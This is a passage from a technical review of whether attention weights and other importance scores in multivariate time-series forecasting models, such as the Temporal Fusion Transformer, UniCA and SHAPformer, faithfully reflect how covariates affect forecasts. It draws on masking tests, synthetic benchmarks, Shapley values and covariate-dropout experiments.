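Joshi and Hauskrecht publish the largest weights for this forecast and for one of lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen:

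| Target | Largest weights |
|---|---|
| Lactate | Bicarbonate 0.221, lactate 0.165, respiratory rate 0.110, troponin T 0.077 |
| Creatinine | Creatinine 0.839, troponin T 0.039, urine output 0.032, urea nitrogen 0.015 |

They offer a medical reason for each entry. For example, bicarbonate buffers the acid that accumulates with lactate, and faster breathing compensates for it. In a second hospital dataset, they find most of the large weights clinically reasonable and suggest that surprising ones, such as a link between a clotting test and albumin, may reflect limited data or confounding. Almost any attention map could be explained this way, by attributing the expected weights to medicine and the unexpected ones to data problems.

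The model's attention scores depend on which variable it is predicting, which variables it has readings for, how long ago staff took those readings and how far ahead it is forecasting, but not on the values of the readings. Joshi and Hauskrecht chose the lactate example because the patient's lactate was dangerously high, but a patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would get the same weights. The weights therefore cannot be a response to this patient's acidosis. They may reflect how lactate usually relates to bicarbonate, or that staff test very sick patients more often.

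Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the attention weights by experiment as well as considering their medical plausibility. Following Serrano and Smith's method, they set the three largest weights to zero in both attention steps, renormalised the rest, and recorded the change in squared error. They then did the same with the three smallest weights. They used PhysioNet, a public dataset with 37 variables from 8,000 intensive-care stays. The unaltered model's average squared error on this dataset is about 0.0023.

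| Weights set to zero | Change in squared error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest | +0.0417 | 0.0415 to 0.0420 |
| Three smallest | −0.0000112 | −0.0000119 to −0.0000105 |

Removing the three largest weights raised the error to about 0.044, roughly 19 times its normal level. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the attention weights are faithful to the model's predictions. The result does show that this model's output depends heavily on how the attention weight is distributed, which is not true of many of the models above.

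### What the masking test leaves open

The conclusion goes further than that, and the target's own last value is the main reason to doubt it. When creatinine was the target, its own weight was 0.839, and when lactate was the target, its own weight ranked second. Joshi and Hauskrecht also report strong weights on the target itself for pH and haemoglobin in the second dataset. Removing the top three variables therefore often removes the target's own history along with two covariates, and most of the damage may come from losing that history. When the model was retrained so that each variable could attend only to itself, its error was 0.00238, against 0.00226 for the full model. The other 36 variables together lowered the error by about 5 per cent, so the increase of 0.0417 cannot measure what they add.

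The size of the increase in error is also suspicious. Masking does not remove the last value $x$, which enters the forecast outside the attention step. If masking had only made both corrections zero, the model would have repeated the last value, which gives an error of 0.00273 on the same data. The masked model's error was about 16 times as large, so its corrections were worse than no corrections, probably because it was averaging its inputs in proportions that did not occur in training.

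The top three published creatinine weights sum to 0.910, so removing them and renormalising multiplies every other weight by about 11. Urea nitrogen rises from 0.015 to 0.16 and cholesterol from 0.013 to 0.15. The model may never produce such weights, whatever the measurement times. Bastings and Filippova warn of the same problem with erasing words from a text, where the prediction may change because the altered text is unlike the training data, even if the missing word was unimportant. Serrano and Smith's renormalising keeps the weighted average from shrinking, but the new proportions may still be unlike those in training.

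Removing the smallest weights, by contrast, could hardly have damaged the model. The eight largest weights in the creatinine example sum to 0.967, which leaves 0.033 for the other 29 variables. The smallest three sum to at most 0.0034, so removing them changes the average very little unless their value vectors are very long. Almost any attention layer would pass this half of the test, even one that ranked the variables in between incorrectly.

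Joshi and Hauskrecht also leave out Serrano and Smith's random control, so their experiment doesn't show how much damage any three variables would do. A random control could mislead, though, because three variables drawn at random from 37 would include the target only 8 per cent of the time. If the target causes most of the damage, the random choice would usually do little, and the weights would appear to rank the covariates well even if they had only identified the target.

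The effect also varies widely between targets. Joshi and Hauskrecht list the errors for 20 of them, including these five, in thousandths:

| Target | Normal error | Three largest weights removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT, a liver enzyme | 2.48 | 3.55 | 1.4 |
| Lactate | 4.66 | 8.58 | 1.8 |
| Creatinine | 2.02 | 9.06 | 4.5 |
| Sodium | 1.02 | 47.92 | 47 |
| Oxygen saturation | 1.52 | 199.62 | 131 |

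An average over such different effects is a poor guide to any one map. For lactate, the example with the most covariates near the top, the error did not quite double. The narrow interval around 0.0417 doesn't make the average a better guide, because it reflects how many predictions were averaged for one trained model. A model trained from another random start could give a different figure.

### A better test of the covariate ranking

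An improved version would keep the target out of the comparison and mask the covariates one at a time. For each forecast $\hat{y}$ and each covariate $j$, the researcher sets the weight of $j$ to zero, rescales the others, and computes the new forecast $\hat{y}_{-j}$. The damage is

$$D_j = |\hat{y}_{-j} - \hat{y}|$$

This measures how much the forecast changes and ignores the true outcome. As Serrano and Smith note, an explanation can be faithful to a prediction that turns out wrong. Squared error mixes a covariate's influence with the forecast's accuracy, because masking a covariate that misled the model would lower the error and make an influential covariate look unimportant. The error is still worth reporting separately.

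The next step is to rank the $n$ covariates by weight and by damage, and compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of covariate $j$. Some invented numbers for a load model, in which load also has a weight, show why this can matter:

| Input | Weight | Damage when masked alone |
|---|---|---|
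| Load (the target) | 0.70 | 9.0 |
| Temperature | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Wind | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Hour of day | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Holiday flag | 0.03 | 0.4 |

Masking the two largest weights would harm the forecasts far more than masking the two smallest, so this model would pass a test like Joshi and Hauskrecht's. Yet the weights rank the four covariates in exactly the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −1. Including load raises the correlation to 0.

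A positive correlation between attention weights and the damage from masking would still need a benchmark. Masking a covariate with a weight of 0.001 changes the weighted average very little whatever the covariate contains, so a long tail of tiny weights will produce some correlation by arithmetic alone. Computing the correlation among covariates with sizeable weights would be more informative, as would testing whether a ranking by gradient predicts the damage better. Repeating the procedure on several trained models would show whether the agreement is a property of the method or a chance result of one training run.

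To check whether unfamiliar weights produced by rescaling affect the ranking, the researcher can keep the original weights and replace the value vector of covariate $j$ with its average over the training data. If this ranks the covariates in about the same way as masking does, the rescaling is unlikely to explain the ranking. Masking one covariate at a time also understates the role of near-duplicates. If two blood tests have the same value vector and equal weights, masking one moves the weighted average less than half as far as masking both, because the other test still supplies the same information. The researcher should therefore also mask groups of strongly correlated covariates together.

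UniCA suits this experiment well because its pooling softmax has no entry for the target that would need to be excluded, and the test requires no retraining. To examine Covariate 13 in the solar sample, a researcher would set its weight to zero, renormalise the remaining weights, and measure how much the forecast changes, then repeat this for each of the other covariates and compare the results. If the gate was nearly closed, masking any one covariate would not change the forecast much, and the order of the weights would make no practical difference to it. Running the test over the whole solar dataset would also show whether Covariate 13 stands out on other days and at other plants.

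## Tests on synthetic data where the right answer is known

Masking can show how much a forecast depends on a covariate, but in real data the target's true dependence on that covariate is unknown. With synthetic data, the researcher knows it because she writes the formula that generates the target. She trains a model on the covariates in the formula and some that have no connection to the target, then compares the reported importance with the formula. For example, she might generate load from temperature and the hour of day, and also give the model a column of random numbers. If the random numbers rank highest, the ranking is wrong about which covariates determine load.

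Synthetic data also avoid a weakness of removal experiments, which is that the value replacing an input may itself disrupt the model. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) tested this on images of handwritten digits, whose black background carries no information. They removed the pixels that an importance score ranked highest and recorded the loss of accuracy. Filling the gaps with the average pixel value gave different results from filling them with black, even when they retrained the model afterwards. They argue that such tests may be unreliable unless researchers know what uninformative input looks like, as they do when they have generated the data themselves.

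Synthetic tests assume that the model uses the pattern planted in the data. Baer (2026) discusses this assumption for classification in *xaitimesynth*, a software package that adds a pattern, such as a burst of oscillation, to a noisy series. The package records the pattern's location so that researchers can score how well an explanation identifies it. If the pattern is the only difference between two classes and a model tells them apart accurately, the model probably uses the pattern. But an accidental difference between the classes can give the model a shortcut. Baer does not test attention weights. The caution applies even more strongly to forecasting, because a model can use the target's history instead of a covariate. For example, a load model can infer the hour of day from last week's load and ignore the hour column.

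### Shapley values

The formula identifies the covariates that matter but does not directly give the size of their effects on a particular forecast. Shapley values are one way to measure these effects. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In forecasting, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the forecast.

Suppose a model forecasts a load of 50 gigawatts given neither the temperature nor the hour, 54 given only the temperature, 58 given only the hour, and 60 given both. Temperature adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The hour adds 8 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full difference of 10 gigawatts.

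With $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq V \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

where $V$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a subset that excludes $i$, and $f(S)$ is the forecast from $S$ alone. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Unlike a softmax weight, a Shapley value can be negative, and it is zero for an input that never changes the forecast.

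Shapley values also handle duplicates better than removing one input at a time. If either of two identical temperature series alone raises the forecast from 50 to 54, and using both raises it no further, removing one changes nothing. One-at-a-time removal therefore gives neither series any credit, while each has a Shapley value of 2. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in forecasting models with redundant inputs, where one-at-a-time scores give too little credit to information that another input could replace.

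$f(S)$ is hard to compute because most models cannot run with an input missing. The usual remedy is to fill the gap with values from other records, which can produce impossible combinations, such as 30 °C in winter.

### The SHAPformer experiment

In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025), Hertel, Pütz and colleagues used Shapley values to check the Temporal Fusion Transformer's variable selection weights. They generated 120,000 examples, each with two weeks of hourly load, and trained on 100,000 of them. The models received the first week's load and both weeks' covariates, and forecast the second week's load.

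For each example, the generating program draws a daily load curve, then shrinks it on Saturdays and further on Sundays. Each day has a 10 per cent chance of being a holiday, in which case it gets the Sunday curve. The month raises or lowers the load by up to 0.1. A slowly drifting series $m$, called the multiplier, scales the load by $0.5 + 0.5m$. Finally, the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The models' covariates were the hour, weekday, month, holiday flag, multiplier and two noise series unrelated to the load.

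Hertel and colleagues computed each input's true importance by applying Shapley values to the program that generated the data. To leave out an input, they redrew it 1,000 times and averaged the resulting loads. They did not redraw anything that the remaining inputs determined. They then summed the absolute Shapley values over many forecasts and converted the totals to percentages.

The study's own model, SHAPformer, is a Transformer trained with each covariate and each past day hidden half the time, so it learns to forecast from any subset of its inputs. It hides an input by setting that input's attention weight to zero. Its explanations are Shapley values computed from the resulting changes in the forecast, and the attention weights themselves play no part in them. The study compared the models' errors (root mean squared error) on the synthetic data and on real German load:

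| Model | Synthetic load | German load (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same hour one week earlier | 0.152 | 652.3 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.119 | 387.0 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.059 | 390.8 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.059 | 263.1 |
| SHAPformer | 0.060 | 265.9 |

If the synthetic errors are in the units of the generated load, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of 0.05 because of the added noise. In that case, the Temporal Fusion Transformer was close to the lowest possible error, and a failure to learn the data cannot explain a wrong ranking.

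The model's past and future selection weights did not resemble the true importance, either separately or in any linear combination. SHAPformer's importance scores were close to the truth except for the month, which it underestimated. The month's effect is small, about the size of the noise.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer also gave the two noise covariates some weight. Lim and colleagues say that variable selection lets the model remove unnecessary noisy inputs, but softmax cannot give an input a weight of exactly zero, so the noise was certain to get some weight. Any weighted average of the two sets would have the same problem. The size of the weight is more informative. With eight past inputs, an equal share is 0.125, and a noise covariate near or above that level would rank alongside useful ones. Even then, the noise might not affect the forecast, because the model could turn it into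 a nearly constant value vector. Han and colleagues also ran an added-noise test on UniCA, which the next section covers.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

The experiment is good evidence that a reader could not have recovered the structure of these data from the selection weights, but weaker evidence that the weights inaccurately reflect what the model did.

One reason is that the standard of comparison favours SHAPformer. Its explanations and the correct answers are both Shapley values, while selection weights are shares of an average inside the model. The weights need not match the Shapley values in size, but a reader who treats them as a ranking would expect the same order. Hertel and colleagues compare them on a bar chart but do not report a rank correlation, so it is unclear how much they disagree.

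The known right answer describes the program that generated the data, but a trained model may use different inputs to reach the same forecast. In these data, last week's load reveals much of what the calendar covariates contain, so one accurate model might rely on the load and another on the calendar, and faithful explanations of the two would differ. Chen and colleagues distinguish explanations that are true to the model from those that are true to the data, and Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that their right answer is meant to be true to the data.

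They estimated the plain Transformer's Shapley values in two ways, with a standard method and with their own, neither of which uses attention weights as scores. Both estimates deviated from the true values, particularly for past load, hour and weekday, although the model forecast as well as any other. One estimate also gave credit to the noise covariates. Either this Transformer relied on different inputs, or the unrealistic combinations of values used to fill gaps distorted the estimates. Methods that don't use attention weights as scores can therefore also disagree with the known answer.

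The researchers could separate the explanations by estimating Shapley values for the Temporal Fusion Transformer itself and comparing them with its selection weights. If the two disagreed, the weights would describe the model poorly, and if they agreed, the model would have found another way to forecast well. The faster of the two estimators took about 8 seconds per forecast on the plain Transformer, so a thousand forecasts at that speed would take a little over two hours.

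### The same models on German load

The real data came from the German grid operator TransnetBW and covered 2015 to 2019, with hour, weekday, month, holidays, temperature and precipitation as covariates. The right answer is not known for real load, so Hertel and colleagues judged the explanations by what is known about electricity demand.

| Method | What ranked highest |
|---|---|
| SHAPformer | Past load, then weekday and hour |
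| Plain Transformer, estimated Shapley values | Hour and weekday, with past load much lower |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, past weights | Load |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, future weights | Hour, temperature and weekday |

SHAPformer's error was about 1 per cent higher than the plain Transformer's, but the two models' importance scores differed greatly. Hertel and colleagues consider both patterns reasonable, since a model can learn the typical daily curve from either the calendar or past load. They trust SHAPformer's ranking more because it did better on synthetic data. That inference is plausible as a claim about the data, but it cannot show that the plain Transformer used its inputs in the same way.

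The Temporal Fusion Transformer is harder to compare because its error was about 49 per cent higher than the plain Transformer's. Part of the extra error came just before Christmas, when the model could not use the holiday flags for the coming days because its attention over time does not let a forecast hour use covariates from later hours. A chart of the average weight on the holiday flag would not show this limit. The high rank of temperature may likewise come from a model that had not found the best way to use its inputs.

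### Finding the right time steps but the wrong variables

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), an early synthetic benchmark, found that saliency methods can correctly identify when important information occurred while misidentifying which variable carried it. These methods score inputs by gradients or by the effect of changing them. The benchmark used classification tasks and did not test raw attention weights.

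Ismail and colleagues built 70 datasets with 50 variables and 50 time steps. In a chosen block of variables and times, they typically added 1 to the values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They then trained several kinds of network, including a Transformer, and applied ten saliency methods. They analysed only models with an accuracy above 95 per cent.

The methods generally found the informative time steps but not the informative variables within them. When one variable had a high score at a given time, almost all the others did too. In many cases the importance maps were no better than random ones. The methods whose top-ranked inputs caused the steepest falls in accuracy when masked often had the lowest precision and recall, which is a further reason for caution about masking tests such as Joshi and Hauskrecht's.

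The researchers got better importance maps by scoring the time steps first and then the variables within the important steps. For one network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block stayed in one place, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. Even the improved scores are far from the maximum of 1.

Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025), in *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, tested only attention over time steps in forecasting. They generated eight datasets, each with its own important variables and time lags. In one, the target depended on variables 1 and 2 at lags of 71 to 77 steps. They compared the attention maps of their model, CrossScaleNet, with those of three others by eye. They judged that CrossScaleNet came closest to the right time steps, though it did not always match them exactly,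 and that the Temporal Fusion Transformer did poorly on two of the eight datasets.

iTransformer attends across series, so its attention weights have no time axis. This explains why its attention map failed to find the right time steps in Delibasoglu and Heintz's tests. A more natural test would have been whether those weights picked out the important variables. Delibasoglu and Heintz instead assessed variables by removing them and by integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a reference input and the real one. With integrated gradients, iTransformer identified the important variables better than the other models did. The model had evidently learned which variables mattered, but the study doesn't show whether its attention weights would have identified them.

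### Scoring variables and time steps together

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of the Temporal Fusion Transformer's own maps in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*. They propose a rival model, IB-Forecast, which uses an on-off mask to select a small part of the input, and the mask serves as the explanation for its forecast. The model forecasts from the selected part, a learned daily cycle, and each series' level and scale.

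The synthetic data have four series, with 96 past steps and 24 steps to forecast. Each series has a daily cycle and some random waves that do not affect its future. Each series also has a 50% chance of containing an event that does affect its future. The event is a six-step bump in the "pulse" version and a 24-step ramp in the "trend" version. The "decoy" version adds a weaker, noisier copy of the bump elsewhere in the same series, and this copy is labeled irrelevant in the answer key.

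An explanation must score every position, meaning each series at each time step. For the Temporal Fusion Transformer, Zheng and colleagues computed this score by multiplying the series' selection weight at that step by the attention weight on the step. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant position scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, which is 0.5 by chance.

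| Explanation | Pulse | Decoy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's mask | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp's contributions | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 |
| Random scores | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights did hardly better than random scores. The test scores only the product of the variable weights and the time weights, so either or both could be at fault. The model's recurrent network may also have carried information about the bump forward, so that attention to a later step still used it. Zheng and colleagues report no forecast error for this model on the synthetic data, so it is unclear how well it had learned the events. Because each event affects only the future of its own series, the test does not cover whether one series helps to forecast another, which is the question for a covariate.

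On the decoy data, too, an explanation can be right about the model but wrong about the data. PatchDecomp forecasts by adding up a contribution from each stretch of input, so its explanation matches its arithmetic exactly. Zheng and colleagues attribute its lower score on these data to the forecaster's use of the decoy. If they are right, the explanation scored lower because it correctly showed what the model used.

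IB-Forecast also selected the decoy when the strength of its information penalty was 0.02, with an AUROC between 0.09 and 0.36, but largely avoided it at 0.1. The researchers used 0.02 for seven of their eight real datasets. Other settings also differed, so this does not prove that the real masks contain decoys, but nobody could check because the right answer for those datasets is unknown.

On real data, Zheng and colleagues kept only the inputs that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the forecast changed. For the Temporal Fusion Transformer on one set of hourly readings from electrical transformers, the forecast changed 2.3 times as much as when they masked every input. On weather data it changed only 0.23 times as much, so the explanation was much more useful there.

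### Recovering planted causes

Some studies use attention to reconstruct a whole network of influences among series. In *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a link from one series to another means that the first improves forecasts of the second. The model gives each series one token, as iTransformer does, and replaces softmax with sparsemax, which can assign a weight of exactly zero. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier load example, sparsemax gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, while softmax gave 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

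The procedure adds up the weights for each pair of series during training and keeps the strongest pairs as candidates. It then shuffles each candidate's values and keeps the link only if the forecast error clearly rises. On four datasets with known links, its F1 scores ranged from 0.586 to 0.857, compared with 0.556 to 0.799 for PCMCI, an established method based on statistical tests. These results suggest that attention weights can help find useful covariates, at least when used with sparsemax and a shuffling check. Because the scores are for the whole procedure, they do not show how many false links were among the candidates before shuffling.

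Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, also recover known links from Transformers trained to forecast. They use relevance scores, which trace the forecast back through every layer to the inputs, instead of raw attention weights, because deep layers mix the tokens. They prove that, under certain conditions, a past value is a direct cause exactly when the predicted distribution is sensitive to it on average. The conditions include a window long enough to contain every cause, no effects within a single time step, and no hidden factor that creates false links. The theorem applies to the best possible forecast, so a trained model must come close to that forecast before its sensitivities can identify the causes.

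## What happens when covariates are removed or altered

Researchers know which covariates the target depends on in synthetic data, but not in real data such as a grid operator's records. To estimate how much a covariate matters in real data, they usually remove or alter it and measure how much worse the forecasts become. Joshi and Hauskrecht's masking test changed the attention weights inside a model. The tests in this section change the inputs instead, so they capture all of a covariate's effects on the forecast, including its influence on the weights of other covariates.

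### The procedures and what each one measures

Researchers alter covariates in several ways, and the results answer different questions.

| Procedure | New training? | What the rise in error measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble the covariate's values | No | Model reliance |
| Blank out the covariate | No | Model reliance, including how badly the model copes with a gap |
| Remove the covariate | Yes | Added predictive value, as far as this type of model can exploit it |
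| Hold the covariate gate at zero | Yes | Added predictive value of all the covariates together |
| Shift the covariate in time | No | Reliance on the covariate's exact timing |
| Add noise to the covariate | No | Sensitivity to errors in the data |
| Supply an extra covariate of pure noise | Yes | Ability to ignore a useless input |

Different tests can give very different answers about how much the same covariates matter. In *Exogenous Dropout*, Hu and Ai (2026) forecast hourly electricity prices a day ahead in five markets, with covariates such as forecasts of load and generation. They compared models against PatchTST, which uses only the price's own history. With PatchTST's squared error set to 100, a covariate model called DAG had an error of 72.5. When they blanked out all the covariates in the trained DAG, its error rose to 123.7.

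Blanking out the covariates raised DAG's error by 71 per cent. Replacing DAG with PatchTST, which was trained without covariates, would have raised the error by 38 per cent, from 72.5 to 100. The smaller figure is closer to the covariates' added predictive value, although PatchTST differs from DAG in more than its inputs. The larger figure overstates that value because it measures how heavily this particular DAG model relied on its covariates, and much of the increase arose because the model had never learned to forecast without them.

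### UniCA's own tests

Han and colleagues report three tests of this kind in an appendix. Each score is a forecast's error divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the last value, so lower is better. The main figures are averages over the 12 datasets without images or text.

In one test of UniCA, Han and colleagues held the gate on all covariates at zero during both training and forecasting. This keeps the adapter's extra parameters but shuts out the covariates, so it shows whether UniCA's gains come from the parameters alone. With Chronos-Bolt as the base model, the mean absolute error was 0.517 with the gate at zero and 0.509 with the covariates, and the squared error was 0.396 and 0.383, respectively. They describe a similar pattern for TimesFM, clearest in the absolute and percentage errors.

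The covariates thus lowered the absolute error by about 1.5 per cent. The difference is small but probably not due to chance in training, since five runs of the full model from different random starts had a standard deviation of only 0.001. The unmodified Chronos-Bolt had an error of 0.521, so an adapter that received no covariate information still improved on it by 0.004, a third of UniCA's total gain. Han and colleagues do not explain this. The self-attention layer after the encoder may be the reason, since it also processes the target's history and could adjust the forecast without any covariates.

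Another test added a single covariate of white noise, random numbers with no relation to anything. The table gives the average of four error measures.

| | Chronos-Bolt | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without the adapter | 0.472 | 0.473 |
| UniCA | 0.457 | 0.472 |
| UniCA with one noise covariate | 0.468 | 0.475 |

The noise removed 0.011 of UniCA's 0.015 gain over Chronos-Bolt, or about three quarters. Han and colleagues see "strong resilience" here, because the error rose only slightly and the Chronos-Bolt version still beat its base model. With TimesFM, the gain was only 0.001, and the version with noise did slightly worse than the base model. The TimesFM version's stability is therefore weak evidence that the adapter can filter out noise, since it had almost no benefit to lose.

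The two tests together are more troubling for UniCA because, with Chronos-Bolt, adding one column of random numbers to the real covariates reduced accuracy about as much as shutting out every covariate. The noise covariate raised the absolute error to 0.518 and the squared error to 0.397, while setting the gate to zero gave errors of 0.517 and 0.396.

The adapter had a chance to learn to ignore the noise, because its scoring network takes a fixed number of inputs and so must have trained with the noise column present. The noise may still have received a substantial attention weight, or it may have disturbed the scores of the useful covariates, which the network computes from all the inputs together. The gate may also have closed in response to the noise and blocked the useful covariates, because it acts on the combined signal.

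The attention weight on the noise covariate could have helped to separate these explanations, but Han and colleagues do not report it. It would also have been a direct check on their claim that the module identifies informative covariates, because the noise column is uninformative by construction, whereas nobody knows for certain how informative Covariate 13 is.

The third test removed the static covariates from two retail sales datasets. On the more varied dataset, the average error rose from 0.656 to 0.680 with Chronos-Bolt and from 0.655 to 0.672 with TimesFM. On M5, the error rose from 0.613 to 0.625 with Chronos-Bolt but fell from 0.613 to 0.609 with TimesFM. These were the only real covariates that Han and colleagues tested as a separate group, but static covariates have no weights in UniCA's attention maps, so the results cannot be compared with a map.

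None of the tests removes a single covariate and compares the loss of forecast accuracy with that covariate's attention weight. The gate and noise results also come from 12 datasets that exclude the solar data, where Covariates 13 and 18 had the highest weights. To support the map, Han and colleagues needed to scramble or remove each solar covariate in turn and check whether accuracy fell most when the covariates with large weights were altered.

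### Gains and losses from covariates in other models

Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, ran one trained foundation model on every task of a public benchmark, once with the covariates and once without. Most of the model's training series had no covariates, so it had learned to forecast without them. The comparison should therefore measure the covariates' added predictive value better than blanking out DAG's inputs does. It still shows only what this model could extract from the covariates, and a better model might extract more.

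| Covariates in the task | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Gain | 95 per cent interval | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-future | 30 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.9 | 19 |
| Past-only | 12 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 to 4.2 | 9 |

The averages combine very different results. For day-ahead German electricity prices, the grid operator's forecasts of load and of wind and solar generation cut the loss by 51 per cent. For daily sales at a chain of drugstores, planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43 per cent. On weekly and monthly M5 sales, eight covariates, including prices and calendar events, changed the loss by less than 2 per cent. The loss rose on 11 of the 30 tasks with known-future covariates, including by 15 per cent on an electricity series with weather covariates. It rose even though the model's synthetic training data included decoy covariates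 with no signal.

Without retraining the model, Meyer and colleagues then shifted the two covariates in the German price task by up to 64 hours in either direction, put their hours in random order, or dropped them. The loss grew steadily with the size of the shift and had roughly doubled at 16 hours, about the same increase as from dropping the covariates. An attention map could not have shown this sensitivity to timing, because the model cuts hourly data into 32-hour patches and its attention across variables gives each covariate one weight per patch, so a shift of a few hours happens mostly inside a patch.

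The model's forecasts were still better with covariates in random order than with none. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the scrambled values still carried information about the general level of load and generation. Scrambling these covariates would therefore make them appear less important than dropping them would, even with the same model and data. A ranking of covariates needs one procedure throughout, and repeating it with another procedure would show whether the order stays the same.

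Covariates can improve forecasts considerably at a much smaller scale than a national market. In *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) forecast the load on 200 low-voltage feeders four days ahead in 15-minute steps. Each feeder is a cable that supplies a few dozen homes and businesses. The table gives the median of the feeders' mean absolute errors, in kilowatts.

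| Model | With covariates | Without covariates | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 3.839 | 4.813 | 25% |
| TabPFN-TS | 4.137 | 4.996 | 21% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 4.110 | 5.118 | 25% |

Three different models lost a similar amount of accuracy, which suggests that the loss reflects the data more than the quirks of one model. The errors also show why accuracy fell. Without covariates, Chronos-2 did worse around noon, when rooftop solar panels feed power into the grid, but about as well as before at night. On one feeder, it forecast a typical solar curve on days when the panels delivered almost nothing.

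The 25 per cent probably overstates what an operator would gain, because the weather data were forecasts made one to three hours ahead. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has weather forecasts that accurate four days in advance. For Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS they removed the holiday and weekday inputs along with the weather, so the weather alone may not account for the full increase, although the noon pattern suggests it accounts for most of it. They cite an earlier study of 100 feeders in which temperature made little difference or harmed the forecasts.

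In the same comparison, a Temporal Fusion Transformer with weather, calendar and feeder data had an error of 5.769 kW, worse than the 5.315 kW from averaging the same weekday over the previous four weeks. Its variable selection weights could still have been plotted as a chart of covariate importance.

### Training a model to cope with missing covariates

The DAG result suggests a remedy, which is to let the model practise without its covariates. Hu and Ai call this exogenous dropout. At each training step, they set each covariate to zero with probability $p$, over both its past and its known future, and scale up the ones that remain:

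$$\tilde{x}_k = \frac{m_k}{1-p}\,x_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. With the paper's setting of $p = 0.3$, the model multiplies each remaining covariate by about 1.43, so the average input stays the same. Dropout stops after training, so the finished model receives every covariate unscaled. SHAPformer, which hid each covariate half the time, uses the same idea.

Hu and Ai tested the trained models with intact covariates and with three kinds of damage. They added noise as large as each covariate's normal variation, shifted the covariates by 3 to 24 hours, or set them all to zero. For electricity prices, the errors relative to PatchTST, in per cent, were:

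| State of the covariates | TimeXer | TimeXer with dropout | DAG | DAG with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −17.9 | −17.3 | −27.5 | −26.1 |
| Noise | +34.3 | +25.1 | +32.2 | +3.4 |
| Shifted | +19.0 | +7.1 | +24.8 | −7.9 |
| All missing | +27.5 | +13.2 | +23.7 | −4.3 |

With dropout, DAG was almost as accurate on intact data, but removing all its covariates raised its error by about 30 per cent instead of 71. Fisher and colleagues warned that equally good models can rely on their inputs to different degrees, and here this was true of two versions of one architecture. The apparent importance of the covariates for electricity prices therefore depended heavily on a single training setting.

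The method has drawbacks in other settings. In Hu and Ai's weather forecasts, dropout reduced DAG's advantage over PatchTST on intact data from 43.8 to 39.2 per cent and made DAG less robust to shifted covariates. With dropout, iTransformer's error on the same intact data rose from 86.5 to 119.5 per cent above PatchTST's, although iTransformer did not train stably in either case.

They also built a model, BoundEx, whose gate could in principle close and leave a forecast based only on the target's history. The gate did not close when the covariates were corrupted in any of the three kinds of data they studied. DAG has no such gate, but when trained with dropout it coped better with corruption than BoundEx did in all three. BoundEx's path back to the target's history did help. Without dropout, noise raised its error on prices to 29 per cent above PatchTST's, compared with 81 per cent when they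 removed that path. Unlike UniCA in the white-noise test, BoundEx was given corrupted data only after training, so its gate had no chance to learn to recognise it. Still, anyone who argues that a gate protects a model from bad covariates should report the gate's values.

Dropout would also make single-covariate tests more trustworthy. If UniCA's adapter had been trained with it, setting Covariate 13 to zero would produce an input like many from training, so a rise in error would be easier to attribute to the missing information.

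### Where altered inputs mislead

Scrambling a covariate can create impossible records, a problem that also affects estimates of Shapley values. For example, if a researcher scrambles solar radiation but leaves the hour alone, some records may show bright sunshine at midnight. Two models that agree on every realistic day may react quite differently to such a record. Scrambling radiation only among records from the same month and hour keeps the combinations plausible, but the test then measures only how much the model uses radiation beyond what the month and hour already imply.

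These tests understate the importance of duplicated covariates, as does masking weights. If a load model averages two identical temperature series, scrambling one adds only a quarter of the squared error that scrambling both in the same way adds, and retraining without one adds no error. Testing related covariates as a group avoids this mistake but gives only one result for the whole group.

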